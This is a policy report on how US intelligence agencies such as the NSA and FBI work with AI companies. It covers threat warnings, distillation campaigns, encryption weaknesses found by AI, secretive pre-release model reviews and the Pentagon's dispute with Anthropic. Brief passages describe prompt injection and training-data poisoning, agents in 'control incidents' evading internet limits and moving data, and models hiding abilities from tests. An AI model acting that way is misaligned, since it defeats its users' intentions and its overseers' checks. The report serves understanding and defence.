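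Defenders reply that a tip only tells the company who is behind an account. In 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said the Justice Department would provide "actionable intelligence" and leave the decision to the companies, Newsday reported. The First Amendment does not protect foreigners acting outside the United States, and a platform may struggle to discover on its own that a supposed American is working for Iran. The inspector general saw no apparent constitutional problem in sharing such information, as long as the FBI did not pressure companies to act on it.

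The defenders have the better argument when the FBI can firmly link an account to a foreign government. Companies ignored some tips without any reported penalty, which suggests they felt free to refuse. Even the plaintiffs in the lawsuit signed a decree that lets agencies give platforms information that the companies are "free to use as they wish". The defenders' argument is weaker for hashtags and themes, because foreign agents and Americans who agree with the message may use the same ones.

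Clear rules would help both sides. Just Security's *Dept of Justice Promises to Declassify Standard Operating Procedure* dismisses the lawsuit's most lurid claims as flimsy or bogus but reports broad agreement among experts that such rules are needed. The risk of coercion extends beyond one administration. Bondi accused the Biden administration of coercing platforms, but in April 2026 a court ruled against Bondi over demands that platforms remove speech, according to Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026).

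Warnings about hackers raise fewer of these problems, because a company that removes an intruder from its network does not silence anyone. But a company may feel pressure to cooperate if the agency controls something the company needs. The same concern applies to the NSA's current power over AI releases.

### How durable were these relationships?

The attack on Google gave the company and the NSA an urgent reason to talk, and the appeals court let any relationship between them stay secret. A liaison that begins in a crisis needs regular business to outlast it, and outsiders cannot know whether Google and the NSA had any or kept talking after the investigation ended.

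The 2013 disclosures showed that a company's trust in an agency depends on how the whole agency behaves. The NSA's security advisers could have kept every promise they made to Google and still lost its trust because their colleagues were tapping its cables. Surveillance under PRISM continued because the law required companies to take part, but sharing what they knew about hackers was voluntary.

The Foreign Influence Task Force lasted just over seven years, and the companies that used it most seem to have valued it. But it was legally and politically vulnerable. One judge's order stopped its meetings and a memo closed it, even though Congress had found in 2019 that intelligence was important in helping platforms identify foreign campaigns. Public rules from the start might have made its tips easier to defend in court, though they probably would not have stopped an attorney general who wanted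 to close it.

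## What is the NSA's AI Security Center charged to do?

The NSA's AI Security Center handles threats to AI systems, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the NSA to work through it to help companies secure the most advanced ones. Congress wrote the center into law in December 2024 and barred the NSA from closing it for three years. That makes it safer than the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which Pam Bondi could close with a memo because it had no law of its own.

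### From an announcement to a law

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the center on September 28, 2023. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center*, it would be the agency's "focal point" for applying foreign intelligence to AI security and for helping to develop guidelines, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Nakasone also said the center would help companies understand threats to their intellectual property. Model weights are among an AI company's most valuable intellectual property, so the center's original plan included protecting them from theft.

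The center combined work that the NSA was already doing. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* mentions the agency's "various" AI security activities without naming the units involved, so it is hard to tell how much of the center was new. Nakasone placed the new center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which already had hundreds of partners and secure ways to talk to them.

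The 2024 law gave the center two specific tasks, according to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*. It must write guidance on countering "counter-artificial intelligence", meaning techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or learning to manipulate it, to undermine its security. It must also promote the secure use of AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. The NSA's director can add other functions. Neither task requires the center to warn a company about an attack, and the law does not mention AI companies that do no work for the military.

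The NSA can close the center from December 2027, but must explain its reasons to the congressional intelligence committees at least six months beforehand. The law also requires the center to be part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which could complicate the agency's current reorganization. In September 2026 General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, told staff that five "mission centers", including one for AI and one for cybersecurity, would replace the existing directorates. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that it was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.

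On October 20, the NSA's website listed the AI Security Center under a new name, the Super Intelligence Security Center. The site had used the old name on October 1, so the name probably changed between those dates. The NSA now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the new name does not limit the center to machines that are smarter than people.

### What counts as AI security?

The NSA defines AI security as protecting AI systems from learning, doing or revealing the wrong thing. Suppose a defense contractor has an AI model that answers employees' questions about company documents. An attacker who adds false documents to the model's training data could make it learn the wrong thing. Instructions hidden in a document could make it do the wrong thing, such as sending files to an outside address. A cleverly worded question could make it reveal a confidential design.

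This definition suits organizations that use AI but fits model theft less well. A spy who copies model weights from a server does not need the model to do anything. A distillation attack is also hard to classify, because each answer may be harmless and only the collection is valuable to a rival.

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, uses a broader definition that covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, along with the chips, servers and software they depend on. Stealing model weights breaches confidentiality, so the definition includes it.

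The NSA's leaders have described a broader role than their own definition sets out. Timothy Haugh, Nakasone's successor, said in September 2024 that the agency could help with "the protection of intellectual property" and the defense of models against misuse, according to the 315th Airlift Wing.

### Guidance and early partnerships

The center publishes guidance with other agencies. In October 2026 it released ten practices for handling "control incidents" with CISA and the AI center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend. During a test, for example, an agent might get around limits on its internet access, move sensitive data or break into another system. The practices should help organizations prepare for, contain and report such incidents, according to NSA (2026).

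The danger in these incidents comes from the AI agent, even if no foreign spy is involved. The guidance could help a company plan its tests, but it is not a warning about a particular threat.

In September 2024 Kristina Walter, who led the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, said the AI Security Center was also forming a small number of partnerships with "big frontier companies" in AI. The NSA wanted to tell them about foreign governments that were attacking or misusing AI systems, so that the companies could stop the activity. It also planned to publish joint advisories with them.

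Walter would not name the companies but said the NSA was choosing those with the most effect on national security. The Washington Times (2024) suggested that the likely candidates were easy to identify, noting that Nakasone had joined OpenAI's board after leaving the NSA and that the State Department was about to meet Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Walter said the team had not dealt with Nakasone as a board member. The newspaper's guess is reasonable, since few companies develop the most capable models, but it does not show that any of them had signed an agreement.

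The agency was still reluctant to name companies in August 2026, when its deputy director did not say which ones were taking part in the government's voluntary model testing, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A public records request is unlikely to reveal the center's partners either, because the 2012 ruling on Google allows the NSA to refuse to confirm or deny its relationships with companies.

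### What does NSPM-11 offer AI companies?

Section 4(c) of the memorandum, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the DNI and the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The NSA must do this through its AI Security Center. The partnerships are meant to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation attacks. The agencies had 120 days, until October 3.

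The memorandum lists six kinds of help that the partnerships "may include", so the agencies could meet the deadline without offering all of them. Companies are free to decline, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes. There appears to be no public report that any of the six had begun under the memorandum by early December 2026, but Section 4(c) does not require the agencies to announce what they have done, so some may have begun.

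**Threat intelligence** could help a company's security staff learn which foreign group is trying to steal its model weights and how that group usually breaks in. The staff could then search their logs for signs of the group. This is the item most likely to be under way, because the center was already seeking such exchanges in 2024. The September 2026 advisory on distillation was open to everyone, so it is not evidence of a new partnership.

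In **joint red-team exercises**, NSA and company staff would attack the company's systems to find weaknesses before a spy does. They might try to copy model weights from a server or trick a model into disclosing confidential data. Because the NSA knows how foreign intelligence services operate, it could try methods that a commercial tester might miss. But the company would be showing its weaknesses to an agency that has kept software flaws secret for its own spying, so it would want to agree in advance on what the NSA could do with the results.

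**Help with vetting personnel** would address the risk that an employee copies model weights for a foreign government. A company can check an applicant's references and criminal record but cannot search intelligence files. The memorandum does not specify whether agencies would advise companies on screening, check names for them or sponsor security clearances. Checking names could catch people ordinary screening would miss, but an innocent applicant could lose a job because of a secret record and never learn why. Clearances generally require US citizenship, which some AI researchers lack.

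**Joint security research** is for work that companies "cannot undertake alone". For example, a company might design hardware that keeps model weights encrypted while the model runs, and the NSA might test it against classified attack methods. The company would learn whether the design failed, but the NSA might not be able to explain exactly how it failed.

**Data center protection** covers buildings and networks. Agencies could advise on who may enter a server room, check equipment for tampering or help look for intruders. AI companies often rent computing power from cloud providers, so the agencies would often need to work with the provider too. This would be easier with a large provider that already exchanges information with the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, as some may.

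**Technical support like that given to defense contractors** would probably include the NSA's free web filtering and scans for known flaws. AI companies with Pentagon contracts can already enroll, so extending the support would mainly benefit companies without one. This should be among the easiest items to start, because commercial providers already run much of the program. These services would do little to stop distillation, because the attackers use the model as customers do, without needing to break into the company's network.

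The partnerships may also give the government influence over companies. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes them as one of the memorandum's incentives, with contract termination as the penalty. A company that depends on government business may therefore feel less free to decline than the word "willing" suggests.

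### Has Congress required an AI security playbook?

Congress has required the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft, but it does not appear to have passed the more demanding "AI Security Playbook" that some members proposed.

Representative Darin LaHood introduced the playbook bill, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), in June 2025. Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate version, FedScoop reported. The House bill would have required the NSA, through its AI Security Center, to identify weaknesses at leading AI developers and their data centers and to determine which stolen secrets would help a rival most. NSA staff would have interviewed experts and visited sites where companies develop AI.

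The playbook would also have addressed when security might require "substantial involvement" by the government in developing or overseeing advanced AI. It would have described a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government facility, with measures to vet staff and protect model weights. The bill did not authorize the government to regulate companies or start the project. The NSA would have sent Congress a progress report within 90 days and a final report within 270, with a version for the public.

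The U.S. Congress (2025) kept the bill's central idea but dropped much of the rest in the defense law for fiscal year 2026, which took effect in December 2025. The law added guidance on "technology theft by nation-state adversaries" to the center's functions. The guidance must identify weaknesses in advanced AI, the parts of its development and supply chain that would be most useful to an adversary, and ways to detect attacks and recover from them. The law does not set a deadline or require visits to AI companies, an analysis of government involvement, or reports to Congress. The NSA is allowed, but not required, to work with companies on the guidance and provide computing resources.

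The law requires the NSA to publish the guidance but lets the agency choose the recipients and share it at a classified level, so the NSA could comply without making the guidance public. The October 2026 guidance on control incidents does not seem to meet the requirement, because it concerns AI agents that act outside their users' intentions, not the theft of models by foreign governments.

Congress is considering a larger role for the center. In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee approved an intelligence bill that would "codify and expand" it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would have the center run a three-year pilot program to share intelligence with AI developers. The center would also have to provide a place where company and academic researchers could study AI security and test models before release, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence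 Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

The Senate pilot would address some of the difficulties of releasing secret intelligence. The center would have to set procedures for lowering the classification of intelligence, which could include tear lines, and could share it with one company or several at once. It could not exclude a company because of its or its employees' political views. But the bill limits the pilot to providers of AI or related infrastructure to an intelligence agency or the Pentagon. A frontier AI company without such business would not qualify, even if foreign spies were trying to steal its model.

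Participants would also need the center's permission to share the intelligence with anyone except an intelligence agency or another provider that meets this description. A company whose outside security firm did not meet it might have to wait for permission before the firm could act on a warning.

Neither bill appears to have become law. Congress passed the center's two existing mandates as part of annual defense bills, and it could do so again. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the next defense bill, but the Senate version had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

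### Staff, budget and results

The center's web page does not list its staff size, budget or results. The government disclosed a request for $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2027, but the Senate committee put the details of its budget recommendations in a classified annex. The House committee said its bill would significantly increase funding for intelligence agencies to use frontier models, which is a separate purpose from funding the center to protect the companies that make them.

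The Washington Times described the center as growing in 2024. The NSA has since cut its civilian workforce, and it is unclear whether those cuts affected the center.

The public can judge the center's work only from its guidance and officials' general descriptions of its partnerships. The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center has published yearly counts, and similar counts for AI companies alone would show whether the "select partnerships" of 2024 became regular exchanges. The 2024 law requires the NSA to report to Congress on the center's effectiveness only if the agency wants to close the center.

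## What warnings have passed between the agencies and AI companies?

The NSA has not published how often its AI Security Center exchanges information with AI companies, but two warnings became public in late 2026. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA told American AI companies that Chinese competitors were copying their models through distillation attacks, though the leading companies already knew much of what the warning contained. In December, the NSA revealed that AI companies had privately told it about discoveries that weaken some of the encryption in use today. Those reports led the NSA to call for faster replacement of vulnerable encryption.

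### The distillation advisory

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of running "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He said the administration would alert AI companies to such threats, let them coordinate against attacks and help them develop defenses, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

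The joint advisory from NSA, CISA and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), followed on September 8. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of sending millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

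Suppose a Chinese company wants its model to write better software. It sends Claude a huge number of programming problems and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic restricts access from China, so the company buys access through a "transfer station", a gray-market service that passes on requests and hides where they come from. The traffic may look to Anthropic like many unrelated customers instead of one large one. If Anthropic blocks one route, the company's software switches to another. The company also checks the quality of the answers for signs that Anthropic has started to alter them.

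The agencies advised American companies to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use and for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately. Other signs include groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and up to millions of questions on a single topic, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

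The agencies also advised companies to give suspected attackers subtly less useful answers, for example with shallower reasoning, and not to tell them, because an attacker who knew about the change could look for a way around it. But a legitimate business that sends many requests could also get worse answers than it paid for, without knowing why. The agencies said companies should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of such changes, but companies would first have to distinguish these researchers and evaluators from attackers.

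The agencies' third recommendation was that AI developers, cloud providers and resellers compare what they see, because an attacker can spread requests so widely that no single company notices the whole campaign. SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not say who would organize this or what legal protection participants would have. The 2015 information-sharing act might cover some of these exchanges, but companies cannot count on Congress to keep it in force.

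### How much did the companies already know?

Some of the most important evidence came from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2026 that Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had distilled their models on a large scale. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that it traced each of three campaigns to a particular lab with high confidence, partly by comparing IP addresses.

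Anthropic had identified three of the six companies in the advisory months before the agencies published it. The agencies also relied on industry disclosures to show that some proxy networks ran tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts at once.

The agencies brought together activity against four American developers, which no single developer could see in its own records. They also described what the Chinese companies did with the answers. For example, they reported that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Anthropic can see the questions sent from an account, but not which model the account's owner later trains. Intelligence collected abroad could fill that gap, although the agencies did not say how they knew. This detail was already partly public, since Kratsios had accused Moonshot AI in June of distilling Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's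 *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

The advisory contains at least one error. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. The companies' own findings still support the main accusation, but the error makes the advisory's dates unreliable for security teams searching their logs.

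The evidence of Chinese government involvement is weaker. The agencies wrote that the distillation was "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state had ordered it. Distillation is therefore a doubtful example of state-backed misuse, even though Chinese companies carried it out on a large scale. China dismissed the accusations, according to the Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

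The advisory was easy to share and fairly specific about attackers' behavior, but it came almost two years after the first campaigns it described. It could still help companies limit further copying. Anthropic was already introducing defenses in April, so the advisory probably had little effect on its decision to act. A smaller developer without its own investigators may have learned more from it.

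Attackers can also adapt much faster than agencies can publish warnings. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Against an attacker this fast, a direct channel between analysts would work better than published warnings, if the agencies had new information to send.

### Warnings about spies and insiders

The agencies may be able to help more against the theft of model weights. If a foreign intelligence service paid an engineer at an AI company to copy a model, the engineer's access might look normal in the company's logs, but the NSA might intercept a message about the payment. The FBI, rather than the NSA, would normally contact the company.

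If the FBI warned an AI company that one of its engineers might be spying, the conversation would probably stay private. The FBI would want to avoid alerting the engineer, and the company would not want customers to know that it had employed a spy. Public information is therefore a poor guide to how often the FBI briefs AI companies on foreign spying or warns them about a particular employee.

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, Defense One reported. Their criticism was about technology theft in general, so it does not show that the FBI failed to warn any particular AI company.

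*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies are also hiring people from US intelligence agencies to help protect them from foreign spies. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA. A former intelligence officer may know which office to call and how seriously to take a vague warning. But former officers can't see new classified reports unless an agency shares them, so hiring them does not replace a standing liaison.

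### What the companies told the NSA about encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many methods depend on mathematical problems that would take an attacker far too long to solve. An AI model that found a faster way to solve these problems could make some of these methods unsafe.

According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), officials and AI companies had been discussing since the summer of 2026 the possibility that AI could break encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing center, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

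Anthropic and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had "promptly reported" these to the government. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret, so outsiders cannot check how quickly they reported the weaknesses.

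By hearing from both companies, the government could learn that two teams had found weaknesses separately, which neither company might have known alone. If so, a foreign team might well find some too. The main argument for a central channel is that it can bring such findings together, since competitors are unlikely to tell each other about their most sensitive research.

### The request to pause

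The Trump administration responded by asking the companies to pause this work. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it and use it to break encryption. Even a short description of a new mathematical method could help a spy, without a copy of the whole model.

VandeHei could not determine whether every company had complied. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said Google had largely stopped in November. Anthropic, Google and the NSA did not respond to Reuters' questions.

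One of the sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, argued that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

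OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more sympathetic to the government. He called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies handle such research and who sees the results.

The case for a pause depends on how China would most likely get the method. If theft is the greater danger, stopping the work leaves less to steal and gives the companies time to improve their security. If Chinese researchers are close to finding it themselves, a pause mainly delays American efforts to learn which systems are at risk. A short pause while officials prepare a public warning is easier to justify than an indefinite one, because the warning gives organizations a chance to protect themselves.

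### From private reports to a public warning

Some companies outside the three AI developers learned about the problem privately. After the NSA's announcement, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal", but gave no details, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Briefing a company like Cloudflare early makes sense because it can change the encryption for many websites at once. The NSA shares malware details with cloud providers for the same reason.

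On December 2 the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The agency said adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. It told owners and vendors of national security systems to list their vulnerable algorithms and make future replacements easier. The call followed private warnings from companies about their discoveries, but the agency did not identify the companies or the algorithms, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026).

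Leaving out the algorithms mattered less than it would in most warnings, because a remedy was already available. A Commerce Department agency had been publishing post-quantum standards since 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI say these rely on different mathematics that doesn't have the same weaknesses. A bank could start moving to the new standards without knowing exactly what was wrong with the old ones. More detail would still help it decide which systems to replace first, especially since some equipment keeps the same encryption for its whole working life.

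A Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws is meant for simpler problems. If an AI model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can fix it and send the fix to users. But a weakness in the underlying mathematics can affect many companies' products at once, so no single maker can repair it.

The public announcements were confusing. On November 30, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on two of the new post-quantum standards, so organizations heard about a possible weakness just before the government urged them to adopt post-quantum encryption faster. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical, and Anthropic and OpenAI later explained that it was unrelated to the weaknesses they had reported privately.

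On the same day as its urgent warning, the NSA said in a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The two messages were compatible, because replacing encryption takes years and may need to start well before a threat is immediate. But according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

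The companies had been consulting the government on what to disclose and when, but the NSA published its warning sooner than even they had expected. Better preparation might have produced one clear message, but it might also have delayed the warning while adversaries continued to collect data.

Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, publicly supported the NSA's advice. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Google and the software community Mozilla also sped up their plans, although Google had already in March brought its target forward to 2029.

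### Which direction has produced more?

In the encryption case, the companies privately warned the government, and the NSA later issued a separate warning to the public. The two warnings fare differently on the five questions.

| Question | Distillation advisory | Companies' encryption reports | NSA's public encryption warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the recipient? | To the industry, not the company | Probably | No |
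| In time to limit harm? | Only further copying | Yes, for data not yet collected | Yes, for data not yet collected |
| Shareable with those who had to act? | Yes | Only with a few | Yes, without the details |
| Did it lead to a change? | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Did a standing channel carry it? | Readers did not need one | Probably | Readers did not need one |

The companies' encryption reports are the better example of an actionable warning because they reached the government before any known attack and led it to issue new guidance. The companies may have had their own reasons to replace their encryption, but the NSA could not have cited their discoveries without hearing about them. A permanent channel probably helped, because the conversations continued for months and the NSA had been forming partnerships with AI companies since 2024. It is unclear whether the AI Security Center or another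 part of the agency handled the reports.

On the public evidence, companies have told the agencies more than the agencies have told them. This is partly because AI companies test unreleased models and watch how customers use the released ones, so they are likely to notice a dangerous discovery or a distillation campaign before an intelligence agency does. The agencies are more likely to have an advantage against foreign spies, but successful warnings about spies are the most likely to stay secret, so the public evidence may understate how much the agencies have told companies.

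The request to pause could make companies less willing to report, because they now know that telling the NSA about a weakness may halt their research. A company that finds another one might wait until it has finished the work. The NSA is considering a rule that would give it a first look at significant findings, according to Geo News. That would make reporting less voluntary, but the agency would still depend on companies to recognize important discoveries and report them promptly.

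## Can the NSA protect, test, buy from and restrain the same companies?

An AI company that asks the NSA for help against foreign spies is asking an agency that also tests unreleased models, uses finished ones and reportedly has a say in when companies may release them. President Trump gave the NSA a central role in a testing program by executive order on June 2, 2026, and three days later directed it in NSPM-11 to help secure willing companies.

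| Role | Public basis | What the NSA could learn or control |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting companies | NSPM-11 | Weaknesses in a company's security |
| Testing models | June 2026 executive order | What an unreleased model can do |
| Using models | Purchases and special arrangements | How useful a model is for spying and defense |
| Delaying releases | None published | When customers get a model |

The roles also overlap inside the agency. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* describes a task force of the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's command for operations in computer networks. The task force will assess how to run companies' models safely on the most classified systems, and most of its technical expertise will come from the AI Security Center. The same people could therefore help the military use a company's model and take that company's calls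 about an attempted theft.

### How the testing works

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mainly concerns models that could help hackers. It gave the NSA, CISA and the Treasury 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking. A model that reaches a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the head of CISA and other officials.

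Suppose a company is finishing a model that can break into practice networks without help. The company can ask the government whether the model meets the threshold. If it does, the company can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. A partner such as a power company could then use the model to find and fix flaws in its systems before criminals get a similar tool. The public might have to wait longer than 30 days, because the period ends when the partners get the model.

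An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who reportedly led the opposition to that draft, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

The order does not authorize any mandatory license or approval for new models. A company can decline the program, but as Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, has pointed out, it can't decline the label, which the NSA can apply without the company's agreement. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn why its model crossed the threshold.

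The label currently carries no penalty. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security firm Black Duck said the open question was whether Congress would eventually tie the review to government purchases or export approvals. If it did, a company that wanted either would find it hard to decline the review.

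DiMolfetta reports that in August 2026 the White House told developers the program would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is a large gap, because testing before release matters most for models that developers cannot take back afterward.

### Rules that the public cannot read

The White House says it finished the framework for these reviews on August 1 but has not published it. The companies taking part can see it, and they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow there, objected that the public cannot judge whether the benchmarks are any good or see who is shaping the rules.

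A nonprofit sued on September 1 for disclosure of the framework, its participants' names and its legal authority (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House cyber office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

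Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer who knew them could train a model to hide its abilities. That reason does not apply to the program's legal basis, and it applies only weakly to the list of participants.

The secrecy matters more if the reviews can stop a release. In December 2026 VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them. He also reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models, the companies or the legal power that officials used. Sources had separately told Reuters that companies paused cryptography research at the NSA's request. That makes VandeHei's account more believable but does not confirm that officials blocked a model.

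The companies may have agreed to wait. Officials may also have used powers outside the June order, such as export controls. Parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked this to Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, but DiMolfetta's August article attributed it to a dispute over export controls. The administration has since lifted the restrictions.

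### What the NSA wants the models for

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference on August 27, "We want access to all the models." He did not say whether any company had given the agency an unreleased model. DiMolfetta points out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or receiving the model to test the security of classified networks. Running a copy on its own computers would give the NSA the most privacy, because the company could not see what analysts asked.

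The NSA already uses versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, according to New York Times reporting that DiMolfetta cites. The agency tests the defenses of US military networks with them and assesses how well they find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

These roles give the NSA mixed incentives. As a tester, it might want to delay the release of a model that is very good at hacking, but as a spy agency it would want to use that model right away. A delay could also help its spying, because its targets would not yet have the model to find and fix their own weaknesses. Nobody has shown that the NSA has delayed a release for this reason, but because the rules are unpublished, outsiders could not tell if it had.

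### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and defense contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

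The Pentagon relied on two legal designations, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts. A federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful in August 2026. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a security risk.

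Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

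The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was excluding Anthropic as a security risk while the president was telling the NSA to help protect leading AI companies. The NSA obtained exceptions that let it keep working with Anthropic. Those exceptions are somewhat at odds with the claim that Claude endangers military systems, although officials might reasonably accept a risk in an experiment that they would not accept across the armed forces.

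### A contract clause for every supplier

NSPM-11 extends the Pentagon's position to AI suppliers generally. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade, materially change or "prevent use of" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy or others in the memorandum. The phrase "prevent use of" is broad enough that an agency could try to apply it to limits like the ones Anthropic wanted, though the clause does not mention them.

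Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, thinks the memorandum leaves open the main question of who decides what a system may lawfully do. He writes that the government has settled who controls a system once the military is using it (Nguyen and Horowitz), but he wants Congress to set the legal limits on what it may do. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

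Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, and the White House lists "threat intelligence sharing" among the acceptable reasons, along with testing and urgent operations. The memorandum therefore seems to account for the risk that cutting off a company could also cut off its information about attacks. But a temporary exception is a poor basis for a standing liaison, because the company would be unsure each year whether the agency still wanted its information.

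A company that lost its government work might also stop qualifying for the NSA's free security services for defense contractors, even though foreign spies would want its model weights just as much.

### Would a company still report its problems?

An AI company might discover that an outsider briefly had access to its model weights, or that a simple trick makes its next model ignore its safeguards. An agency whose only job was protection could help fix the problem and check whether other companies had it. The NSA could do the same, but its testers might also delay the model because of the problem, and its hackers might want to use the trick against foreign systems. A cautious company lawyer would therefore advise telling the NSA as little as possible.

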